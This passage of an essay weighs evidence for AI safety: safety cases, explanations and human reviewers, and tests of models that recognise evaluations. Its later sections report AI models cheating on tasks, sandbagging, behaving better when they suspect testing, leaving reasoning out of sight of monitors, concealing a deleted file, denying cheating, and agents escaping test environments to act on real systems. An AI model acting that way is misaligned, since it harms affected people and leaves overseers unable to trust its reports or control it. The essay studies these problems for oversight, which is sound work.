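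Haddon-Cave said in 2013 that the government had accepted almost all of his recommendations, but the new name did not last. The authority's current manual still uses "safety case" and defines it as a compelling argument that a system is safe, which is close to the wording he wanted to replace. Some of the old problems also survived. According to the manual, safety cases were "all too often" just a store of evidence with no coherent thread linking it to the claim. The authority commissioned research on the problem, and the researchers reported in October 2016, seven years after the review.

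### Do safety cases make anything safer?

Nobody has good evidence on whether safety cases work. In a 2020 paper, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases, wrote that more and more industries were adopting them despite little empirical evidence of their benefits. Supporters had made many claims, and critics had raised plausible objections.

Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "experienced much higher accident rates". Peter Wilkinson, a consultant, disputed this in a review of her paper, also titled *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. Her comparison is weak evidence regardless. Governments tend to require safety cases where the work is dangerous, and Britain required them offshore because of Piper Alpha. High accident rates in those industries may have led to the safety cases rather than resulted from them.

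Comparing one industry before and after a reform would avoid that problem, but major accidents are so rare that the comparison would provide little evidence. Suppose an industry has one major accident every ten years on average, and safety cases cut that rate in half. The industry would then have a 74% chance of having at most one over the next 20 years. If safety cases did nothing, the chance would still be 41%. That outcome would therefore be only 1.8 times as likely if safety cases halved the rate as if they did nothing, and other changes in technology or training could easily account for a drop in accidents.

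Researchers can learn more from organizations where harm is common enough to count. THIS Institute's *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety* evaluated a program that ran at nine British hospitals from 2011 to 2016. The program was the first documented attempt to use safety cases for clinical pathways, the series of steps in a patient's care. Such a study can show how staff find and describe risks, but nine hospitals are too few to reveal a modest effect on serious harm. The program also taught a broader method for identifying risks, so any improvement would be hard to credit to the safety cases alone.

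## Explanations and human reviewers: experiments on misplaced reliance

Few people who act on an AI system's advice see a safety case for the system. They are more likely to see an explanation, in which the system gives reasons for its answer, or to hear that a person approved the result. Many researchers expect explanations to build trust. In *Who to Trust, How and Why*, Duenser and Douglas (2023) reviewed 172 AI papers that discuss trust and found that 108 connected it with transparency or explainability. Many of the 108 assumed the connection, and where there was evidence, it was often unclear.

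Experimenters have to include some wrong advice to find out whether explanations inform people, because even a clear rise in trust would only show that explanations reassure them.

### Counting two kinds of acceptance

In a typical experiment, researchers show people a mix of correct and incorrect AI answers and record how often they accept each kind. The gap between the two acceptance rates measures discernment. Someone who accepts every answer or rejects every answer has a gap of zero.

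Suppose that people accept 80% of a system's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. After the developer adds explanations, the rates rise to 95% and 85%. The gap between the two rates has fallen from 30 points to 10, and the likelihood ratio of an acceptance (the first rate divided by the second) has fallen from 1.6 to about 1.1. Trust has still gone up, so a developer who relied on a survey would probably consider the explanations a success.

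Whether people now make better decisions depends on how often the system is right.

| Share of the AI's answers that are right | Correct decisions without explanations | Correct decisions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 55% |
| 70% | 71% | 71% |
| 90% | 77% | 87% |

When a system is very accurate, explanations can therefore improve decisions while making people worse at noticing errors. But in the bottom row, people would have done even better by accepting every answer without reading it.

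Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found this problem in nearly all the earlier studies they reviewed. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with an AI's help and explanations, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

### Empty and misleading explanations

In an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the researcher had only a few pages to copy, 60% agreed if given no reason and 94% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the reason was merely "because I have to make copies".

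Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, ran a similar experiment with a mock-up of a diet app. Thirty people planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch anyway. Ten participants saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw empty ones, such as a statement that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". Empty explanations produced about the same trust ratings as real ones, and both mostly produced higher ratings than no explanations. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, but four people in each of the other groups did.

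With ten people in each group, a difference of zero against four could arise by chance about one time in eleven. The empty explanations also weren't completely empty, because one promised the best result from the recommended meal, and the four people who chose salad after reading it said they wanted the best result. Salad was not a wrong answer, so the study could measure whether explanations reassured people but not whether people could tell good recommendations from bad ones.

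An explanation can also mislead people while accurately describing a system's behavior. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built a model for bail decisions that used defendants' race and gender, the two facts that law students in their survey most wanted such a model to ignore. To explain the model, they generated a simpler set of rules that left out race and gender and used past jail terms and missed court dates, which the students considered relevant. The rules still gave the same verdict as the model for 98% of defendants, because other facts about a defendant are correlated with race and gender and can stand in for them.

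The researchers showed 41 law students either the model itself or one of three explanations. Only 9% of those who saw the model would have trusted it enough to use it, compared with 88% of those who saw the misleading rules. The groups had only about ten people each, but the difference is large. Even if everyone shown the same explanation for a fair model would have trusted it, trust would be only 1.14 times as likely for the fair model as for this one (the likelihood ratio). In Bacharach and Gambetta's terms, an explanation like this is a sign that impostors can easily copy.

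Six other students could explore the model themselves, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it. The sample is too small to prove much, but a developer will find it harder to mislead users who choose their own questions.

In an experiment, Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. The researchers did not try to mislead participants. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so accepting every answer was not the best strategy. All participants who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short argument for the logic questions.

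On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, compared with 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when an explanation was added. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects roughly canceled, as in the middle row of the invented example.

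Book reviews were an exception, because explaining the AI's answer improved people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of its mistakes there were on reviews that people found easy, so participants may have noticed the mistakes and become more careful.

### Does the pattern hold for language models?

Language models usually explain their answers in fluent prose. Some also show the reasoning they write before answering, and researchers monitor this reasoning for signs of misbehavior. Two recent experiments measured how such text affects whether people accept right and wrong answers.

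In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people factual questions with answers from a fictional model called Theta. Some answers came with an explanation, links to sources, or both. The researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used harder problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high school graduates who knew some science but mostly could not solve the problems. Each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. Each group had 25 people.

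| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues: answer only | 67% | 78% | −11 |
| With an explanation | 78% | 83% | −5 |
| With sources | 73% | 68% | +5 |
| With both | 80% | 77% | +3 |
| Palod and colleagues: answer only | 60% | 54% | +6 |
| With the model's reasoning | 75% | 54% | +21 |
| With a summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% | +15 |
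| With an explanation arguing for the answer | 74% | 58% | +16 |
| With arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | +21 |

The pattern holds only in part. In the larger study, explanations again raised acceptance of wrong answers. But they raised acceptance of right answers by more, so the gap moved slightly in the right direction. (It started below zero because the true answers were surprising and the false ones sounded plausible.)

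Palod and colleagues claim in their abstract that displayed reasoning makes people accept more answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures do not support this, since displayed reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones at 54%. One-sided explanations raised both rates, but only slightly for wrong answers. The gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers widened with every kind of explanation. But each percentage comes from only about 100 judgments, so even the increase in that gap from 6 points to 21 with displayed reasoning could easily be chance.

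Explanations narrowed the gap in the invented example, but neither experiment shows the same effect. This may be because a language model's explanation often contains claims that a reader can check, whereas highlighted words give the reader less to check. Three of Theta's explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself.

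Participants in the study by Palod and colleagues were poor judges of whether the displayed reasoning had helped them. When they rated it as helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they rated it as unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. A developer that chose explanations by user ratings could therefore end up with the more persuasive ones.

Readers also miss some kinds of error more than others. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, put errors into a model's reasoning about moral situations and asked 800 people whether they saw any. People reported an error in 69% of cases with a contradiction and 66% with an invented detail, but only 39% where the reasoning left out an important step. They also reported one in 16% of cases where the researchers had added none. People were therefore only about 1.4 times as likely to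 report no error when none had been added as when a step was left out, so finding nothing wrong is weak evidence that nothing is missing. Omissions were also the most common kind of error in the ordinary output of six models. Readers who aren't asked to look for errors probably catch even fewer.

### Confident wording and labels

Park and colleagues also varied how confident the reasoning sounded. Words such as "definitely" and "obvious" made people less likely to notice errors but left their trust ratings unchanged, so a survey of trust would have missed the harm.

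Confident wording can help if it matches the model's internal confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports that when explanations reflected this confidence, people overestimated the accuracy of the answers less and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

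Labels can likewise change what people say about a system without changing what they do, or the reverse. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that tended to flatter and agree with them. Explicit warnings lowered their trust ratings by less than a fifth of a standard deviation and did not reduce the chatbot's influence. A plain notice that they were talking to an AI had no significant effect on their ratings.

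*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) suggests that certificates on automated investment advisers may affect how people invest without changing how much they say they trust the adviser. Earlier studies of labels found mixed effects on trust. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence that people sometimes follow advice from AI they call untrustworthy. Experiments on labels therefore need to record people's decisions as well as their stated trust.

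Labels could also distract people from the content. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people were less confident when a comment contained faulty reasoning, but only if it wasn't labeled as written by a human or an AI. The drop was tiny, from 3.90 to 3.79, and the differences between the labels were not significant, so this is weak evidence at most.

One person interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) expected AI labels to create trust because professionals would have approved the system. Another wanted a central body to issue the labels so that companies could not make up their own. To test a label properly, researchers would have to put it on good and bad systems at the same rates as real certifiers do, and see whether people then chose better.

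### Answers that people can check

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, links to sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones more than explanations did. The links raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and cut acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points, although only about 28% of people clicked on one. Adding an explanation to the links brought acceptance of wrong answers back up from 68% to 77%.

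The links were real and relevant, which isn't guaranteed. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations increased trust even when they only weakly supported the answer. People who saw links to sources also felt more confident in their final answers, including when Theta was wrong. A link helps if someone follows it, or if the developer expects someone to and takes care to get it right.

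The form of an explanation may hardly matter if people can easily check the answer. *ReTrace* (2025), a small study, compared three ways to display a model's reasoning, and people correctly judged 16 or 17 of 18 answers with every display. The researchers attributed this to the answers being easy to verify. In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who said they knew the solution judged the AI's answer correctly 80% of the time without any explanation. Those who said they couldn't solve the problem were right 47% of the time, no better than guessing.

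This is a problem for using explanations as a safeguard, because the people who most need an explanation are the least able to check it. Seeing arguments for both sides may help them. In the exam study, such arguments led to the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, though the sample was small. Bansal and colleagues tested explanations that included arguments for a second answer only when the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the low-confidence advice less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

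### When a person has to approve the decision

Human reviewers face the same difficulty. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and its reviewer accepts 95% of its right decisions and 85% of its wrong ones, like the people who saw explanations in the invented example. Then 9% of the decisions the reviewer approves will be wrong, compared with 10% if there were no reviewer. The reviewer's approval makes a decision only slightly more likely to be right, however much it reassures applicants.

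Psychologists call excessive deference to computers "automation bias". *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues) describes it as an initial tendency to overestimate how trustworthy a system is for certain tasks. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, often appears after people have seen a system fail. Training does not simply remove the problem, because experts may reject good advice in favor of their own judgment.

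Ben Green examined 41 policy documents in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Twenty of them restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, a rule an agency can avoid by adding a person who approves everything. Another 14 stressed that officials must be free to overrule the algorithm. The remaining seven required human involvement to be "meaningful", which generally meant that reviewers should be able to disagree with the system, understand it and avoid depending on it. Several suggested explanations to help reviewers understand the system, but the experiments give only limited support for that.

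Green argues against these policies because most research shows people can't reliably correct an algorithm's errors and biases, and because requiring them to do so can lead people to accept a flawed system. Wisconsin's supreme court, for example, allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania defended a child-welfare algorithm by arguing that its staff were willing to use their discretion, so the tool would have few if any unintended harmful effects. If staff can't tell when the score is wrong, their discretion offers little protection. But the officials who chose the tool can still cite that discretion to answer critics, and it shifts responsibility away from them and the vendor.

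The second argument is persuasive even if the first is somewhat too strong. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people working with the AI did better on all three tasks than people or the AI did alone. But the conditions were unusually good. People and the AI were about equally accurate, and on two of the tasks people could easily spot some of the AI's mistakes. On the reviews, participants also learned after each answer whether they had been right, while a caseworker may not find out for years, if ever.

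### Planning for reviewers who fail

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts much of Green's evidence and asks how to design oversight if reviewers are fallible. Laux takes the answer from democratic theory. Democracies use elections, courts and limited terms of office to guard against incompetent or corrupt officials, and people can reasonably trust a government partly because it has these protections.

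For AI, this means someone should check the reviewers too. Laux distinguishes people who take part in a decision, such as a doctor using a diagnostic program, from people who examine decisions afterward, such as auditors and appeal panels. Both may lack the necessary skill or have the wrong incentives. Laux proposes six principles, including justifying the choice of reviewers with evidence that they can do the job, rotating auditors, giving people a way to appeal, and publishing how well the oversight works.

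The principles can conflict. Rotation makes it harder for a company to win over its auditor, but a new auditor knows less about the system, a problem that Duflo and colleagues also saw in financial auditing. Laux expects all the principles that apply to improve incentives but is less sure about their effect on competence. Nobody has tested these proposals as a package.

The benefit of collective decisions, another of the six principles, depends on how they are set up. A draft of the EU's AI Act required two people to confirm certain biometric identifications. If two reviewers each accept 85% of wrong decisions and judge independently, both will accept 72% of them. Reviewers who read the same misleading explanation will probably make many of the same mistakes, so the true figure would be higher. Laux thinks that two people are almost always too few to gain much from pooling their judgments,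 and warns that larger groups can amplify errors as well as correct them.

Green proposed that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they should have to show that their form of human oversight works, by experiment if necessary. Laux proposed also publishing the results. An agency could keep testing after that, as the TSA does at checkpoints, by mixing decisions it knows to be wrong into a reviewer's ordinary work. It would have to count both the wrong decisions reviewers approve and the right ones they reject, since a reviewer could pass a test for missed errors by rejecting everything. Testing this way would work for a misread X-ray or a miscalculated benefit, but it would be much harder for a disputed question of fairness, where, as Laux points out, people first have to agree on what a good outcome is.

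## Safety tests on AI models that can tell they are being tested

Mixing files with known mistakes into a caseworker's workload works as a test because the caseworker can't tell those files from ordinary cases. Developers similarly test AI models with evaluations, in which they give a model prepared tasks and score what it does. But recent models can often tell an evaluation from ordinary use, so a good result may show only how a model behaves when it expects to be scored.

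Capability evaluations test whether a model can do something harmful, such as break into a computer network. If the model fails, developers infer that it could not cause that harm even if it or its user tried. Conduct evaluations test whether a model misbehaves when it has the chance, for example by cheating on a task or going beyond what the user authorized. If the model behaves well, developers infer that it will also behave well elsewhere. As models become more capable, fewer of them fail the capability tests, so the case for their safety depends more on their conduct and on safeguards.

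### Abilities that a test fails to draw out

A model that completes a harmful task has the ability to do it, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or have testers who didn't find the right way to use it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the software flaws of a certain type. Other researchers gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. If a developer had set the danger threshold at 50%, the model would have wrongly passed the first test. When testers make so little effort, capable and incapable models would both score near the bottom and be about equally likely to pass, so the likelihood ratio of a pass would be close to 1.

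Refusals can also hide a model's abilities. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, but a user may later find a way around the refusals. Several of the biological and chemical scores in Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 therefore come from an earlier version of the model without safeguards against harmful requests. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed.

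Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish an upper limit on what a model can do. They think this matters less when the risk is people misusing the model, because testers then only need to draw out more of its abilities than attackers could. Testers may manage that if they have versions without safeguards and nobody steals the model. A model acting on its own is harder to assess, since it might use abilities that no tester drew out. It might also do badly on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Training the model on the task can counter sandbagging, but only if people have examples of the task.

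METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, tried to get a quick upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's abilities by giving it 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests, and METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to set a limit. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

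Judgments like METR's are reasonable. Barnett and Thiergart slightly overstate the point when they write that failing to find an ability is not strong evidence that the model lacks it, because failing after a long and skilled attempt can be fairly strong evidence. But readers can't tell from a score alone how hard the testers tried.

### From a score to a safety decision

Developers also have to decide which results are too dangerous. Anthropic describes its thresholds in words. For biological and chemical weapons, a model crosses the higher threshold if it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 did not, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic admitted that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model crosses the lower threshold, and applied the corresponding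 protections anyway. This is sensible when a test is weak, because a false pass does less harm if the developer acts as though the model had failed.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews the system cards (test reports) that developers publish with new models, criticizes how Anthropic gets from results to decisions. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses an exercise in which teams worked on biology problems with the newer Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The equivalent estimate for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Anthropic again decided that the model was below the higher threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but asks what number would have put it above. If nobody sets that number beforehand, almost any result can fit the conclusion that the model is safe, and the test would not meet Deborah Mayo's requirement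 that a test be likely to expose a false claim.

Mowshowitz disagrees with Anthropic about a different threshold, for models that greatly speed up research. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below this threshold partly because it judged that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's AI progress. In November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 and possibly as much as 3. Because that range extends above 2, the estimate doesn't rule out a doubling.

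Mowshowitz accepts two of the three risk decisions he discusses, one of them tentatively. He mostly objects that readers cannot reach Anthropic's conclusions from the published results without relying on Anthropic's judgment.

### Volkswagen's software and evaluation awareness

For years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. The pollution controls worked properly during the test and much less well on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. The laboratory readings were accurate, but the engines seldom ran that way in normal driving. Researchers found the discrepancy by putting instruments in the cars and driving them, and US regulators made the deception public in September 2015.

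Evaluation awareness is an AI model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat on emissions tests, but a model can become aware of tests without anyone intending it, as a side effect of getting better at understanding its situation. If the model then behaves better than it otherwise would, a test of its conduct is misleading in the same way the emissions tests were.

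Suppose that 90% of models are fit and that a test passes all of them. The test catches 80% of the unfit models that don't recognize it and none of those that do. The table shows what happens as more models recognize the test.

| Unfit models that recognize the test | Unfit models that pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Chance that a model which passed is fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 5 | 97.8% |
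| 10% | 28% | 3.6 | 97.0% |
| 50% | 60% | 1.67 | 93.8% |
| 90% | 92% | 1.09 | 90.7% |

If models recognize the test in half of the cases, it catches only 40% of unfit models. The false-pass rate triples from 20% to 60%, although the test hasn't changed.

Repeating the test can help if unfit models recognize it on some runs but not others. If every unfit model recognizes it half the time, at random, ten runs will catch more than 99% of them. But if half of the unfit models recognize it every time, no number of runs will catch those, and the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 2.

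A high rate of test recognition isn't necessarily a problem, because a model can know it is being tested and still behave as it would anywhere else. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this evaluation invariance, and Anthropic encourages it in Claude's constitution. To judge how much a passing result shows, a reader needs to know how much the model's behavior changes when it suspects a test.

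### How often models suspect a test, and what they do then

In October 2025, it was still news when a model remarked on being tested. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had told safety researchers it would prefer them to be honest about what was happening.

Anthropic now looks for such suspicions in the model's internal state as well as in what it writes. An investigator uses interpretability tools to take partial readings of that state, and a judge model scores each test transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect the suspicion to a concrete choice the model made. According to cheema, who quotes the system card for Mythos 5.2, 43% of the transcripts from that model's automated conduct audit scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

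cheema's complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behavior, either in which direction or by how much. The direction isn't obvious. A model that suspects a test might be on its best behavior, but it might also take less care because it thinks nobody real can get hurt. The first would make the audit too favorable and the second too harsh.

An outside researcher, peralice (2026), tried to measure the effect directly in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* by running Claude Fable 5.2 in an artificial environment that gave it a chance to cheat. (Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).) The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence identifying the environment as part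 of a benchmark of agents' behavior. The same sentence made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%.

This was a couple of days' work in one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds, 34% may understate how often the model would cheat when it suspects nothing. Suppose that, without the added sentence, it suspected a test in half of the runs and cheated in 7% of that half. It must then have cheated in 61% of the other half to average 34%.

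This experiment changes one factor and measures the effect, like the one Jacovi and colleagues proposed for trust. Developers could run the same comparison in many environments at little risk and publish both rates.

OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, are harder to interpret without such a comparison. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then drew on the incident to build an evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In its launch announcement, OpenAI cited this as one piece of evidence that customers could delegate tasks to the new model with greater confidence.

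The fall from 48% to zero may reflect better conduct, but it may also reflect recognition of the test or training on similar situations. OpenAI expanded its account of the limitations on September 9, six days after it first published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), adding that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and that people should read the results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness. This is a fair description of what the evidence supports, and it is more cautious than the announcement.

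### Written reasoning as evidence

Testers can also catch misconduct by reading the reasoning that many models write out before they act. If a model writes that it is about to cheat, or that it is behaving well because someone is watching, the tester doesn't have to guess this from its actions. Developers also use AI monitors to read this reasoning while a model works.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, studies how long this will last. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines "monitorability" as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how the ability to oversee AI was likely to change. AISI then tracked the relevant properties in its tests of unreleased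 models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than expected.

One of these properties is a model's need to write its reasoning down. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), an account of the report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working. The previous best among the models tested was problems that would take the student about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to. In a simulation where the monitor saw only actions, recent models got past it clearly more often than earlier ones.

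The same account describes signs that models take being observed into account. In one test before release, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. Anthropic's system card reports 43%, but that figure comes from different testing and counts only suspicions linked to a choice. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

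AISI's findings have limits. A model that leaves out content on request might not do so unprompted, and AISI gave no figures for how common this is in ordinary use. The models also struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. In the simulation, the monitor caught nearly all attempts that needed the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misconduct is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

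These changes weaken clean reasoning as evidence more than they weaken incriminating reasoning. If a model writes that it intends to deceive its user, that is still good evidence. But as models do harder tasks without writing out their reasoning, more unfit models will produce harmless-looking text, and the likelihood ratio of a clean transcript will fall. The problem is worst where the reasoning is the only clue. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) describes research that found monitoring can fail in this situation.

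It also makes evaluation awareness harder to track. If a future model mentions tests less often in its reasoning, it may have become less suspicious, or it may have stopped writing its suspicions down.

### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

On December 1, 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and measures the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one example from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

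OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%. The seven lowest rates all belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic models. The test clearly separates systems. Over ten independent runs, a model with the lowest rate would have a 92% chance of never cheating, while one with the highest rate would have about a 1 in 20,000 chance.

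Gray Swan writes the scenarios itself and keeps them private so that they stay out of training data. That makes the results harder to copy, in Bacharach and Gambetta's sense, than those of a published test, because a developer can't train its model on the scenarios. But secrecy doesn't stop a model from recognizing that it is being tested.

It is harder to tell whether the rates predict what agents do in actual use. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) argues that they do, because cheating when little is at stake is a warning about settings where more is. Some evidence for this comes from an August Anthropic study, mentioned in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously in other ways. This is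 a reason to worry about models with high rates, but it doesn't show that a model with a low rate is safe.

On Gray Swan's scenarios, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated 4.1% of the time. On an unfinished benchmark that peralice helps to run, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. Because a threefold difference on one set of artificial tasks was absent on the other, buyers have little reason to expect either set to predict small differences between models in their own offices. peralice also found that Fable 5.2 still exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task, and suspects that the model improved mainly at avoiding situations that look like traps.

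The rates also depend on the wording of the task. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra had to play chess as a test of its own ability. Astra used a chess program in all 20 games, but in none of five after Hoang defined "own ability" as the model's own thinking. A misunderstanding may partly explain the first result, or the definition may have made it clearer what the testers were looking for.

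Someone also has to decide which runs count as cheating, and the people and AI judges who usually do this can be unreliable (Efroni, 2026). At first, peralice mistook several of Fable 5.2's cheating runs for grader errors because the model had misdescribed its solutions. Efroni's *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* builds loopholes into tasks so that a program can detect when a model uses one.

A low rate of cheating can still add up to many cases. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that AISI tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks in 2026, and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked. Even a model that cheats in 0.8% of runs has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 runs. If that rate held in ordinary use, a million tasks would include about 8,000 cases of cheating.

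The tracker is therefore useful for ruling models out. A company has good reason to keep a model with a rate above 50% away from important work. To learn how far to trust the lower rates, researchers would need to compare the ranking with the misconduct that users of the same models experience.

### More realistic tests

If models recognize tests because the tests look artificial, testers can make them look more like ordinary work. In the invented example, if only 10% of unfit models recognized the test instead of 50%, the likelihood ratio would rise from 1.67 to 3.6.

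A realistic test of a dangerous ability can itself be dangerous. AISI used to give agents internet access in its cybersecurity tests, because a real attacker would have it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the task and took actions that affected real people and organizations. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reassessing how it designs tests. Each restriction makes a test safer, but may also make it easier for a model to tell the test from the real world.

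In follow-up tests after the incident, newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the models improved because of better training or because they knew they were being tested. More realistic tests might have settled the disagreement. Both organizations had much better access than the public does, so an outsider who sees only the improved score cannot tell which explanation is right.

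### Looking inside the model and watching it in use

Measuring awareness inside the model, as Anthropic does, can catch suspicions that a model doesn't write down, and it doesn't require a perfect imitation of ordinary work. But the tools may miss a suspicion, and the judge that scores the readings is itself an AI model, so a false pass is possible at this stage too. Researchers can estimate how often this happens for known faults by first planting those faults in a model. Even a correct reading shows only that a suspicion was present and connected to a choice. Researchers need an experiment to find out what the model would have done without the suspicion.

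Monitoring after release is the closest equivalent to driving Volkswagen's cars on the road. It covers real tasks, in much greater numbers than any test, and gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. It can also correct a false pass if the developer is willing to restrict or withdraw a model that does worse in use than in testing.

Monitoring comes too late to prevent some harms, and a model that knows it is monitored in ordinary use may behave as if it were always in a test. That would be fine if monitors could see everything, but AISI's results suggest they won't, at least if they rely on written reasoning and records of actions.

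The Hugging Face incident shows that waiting until release can also be too late, because harm may happen during testing. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organization Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with bad aims would do damage during training or internal tests. Some testers therefore want outside evaluations to begin during training.

### Less time and limited access

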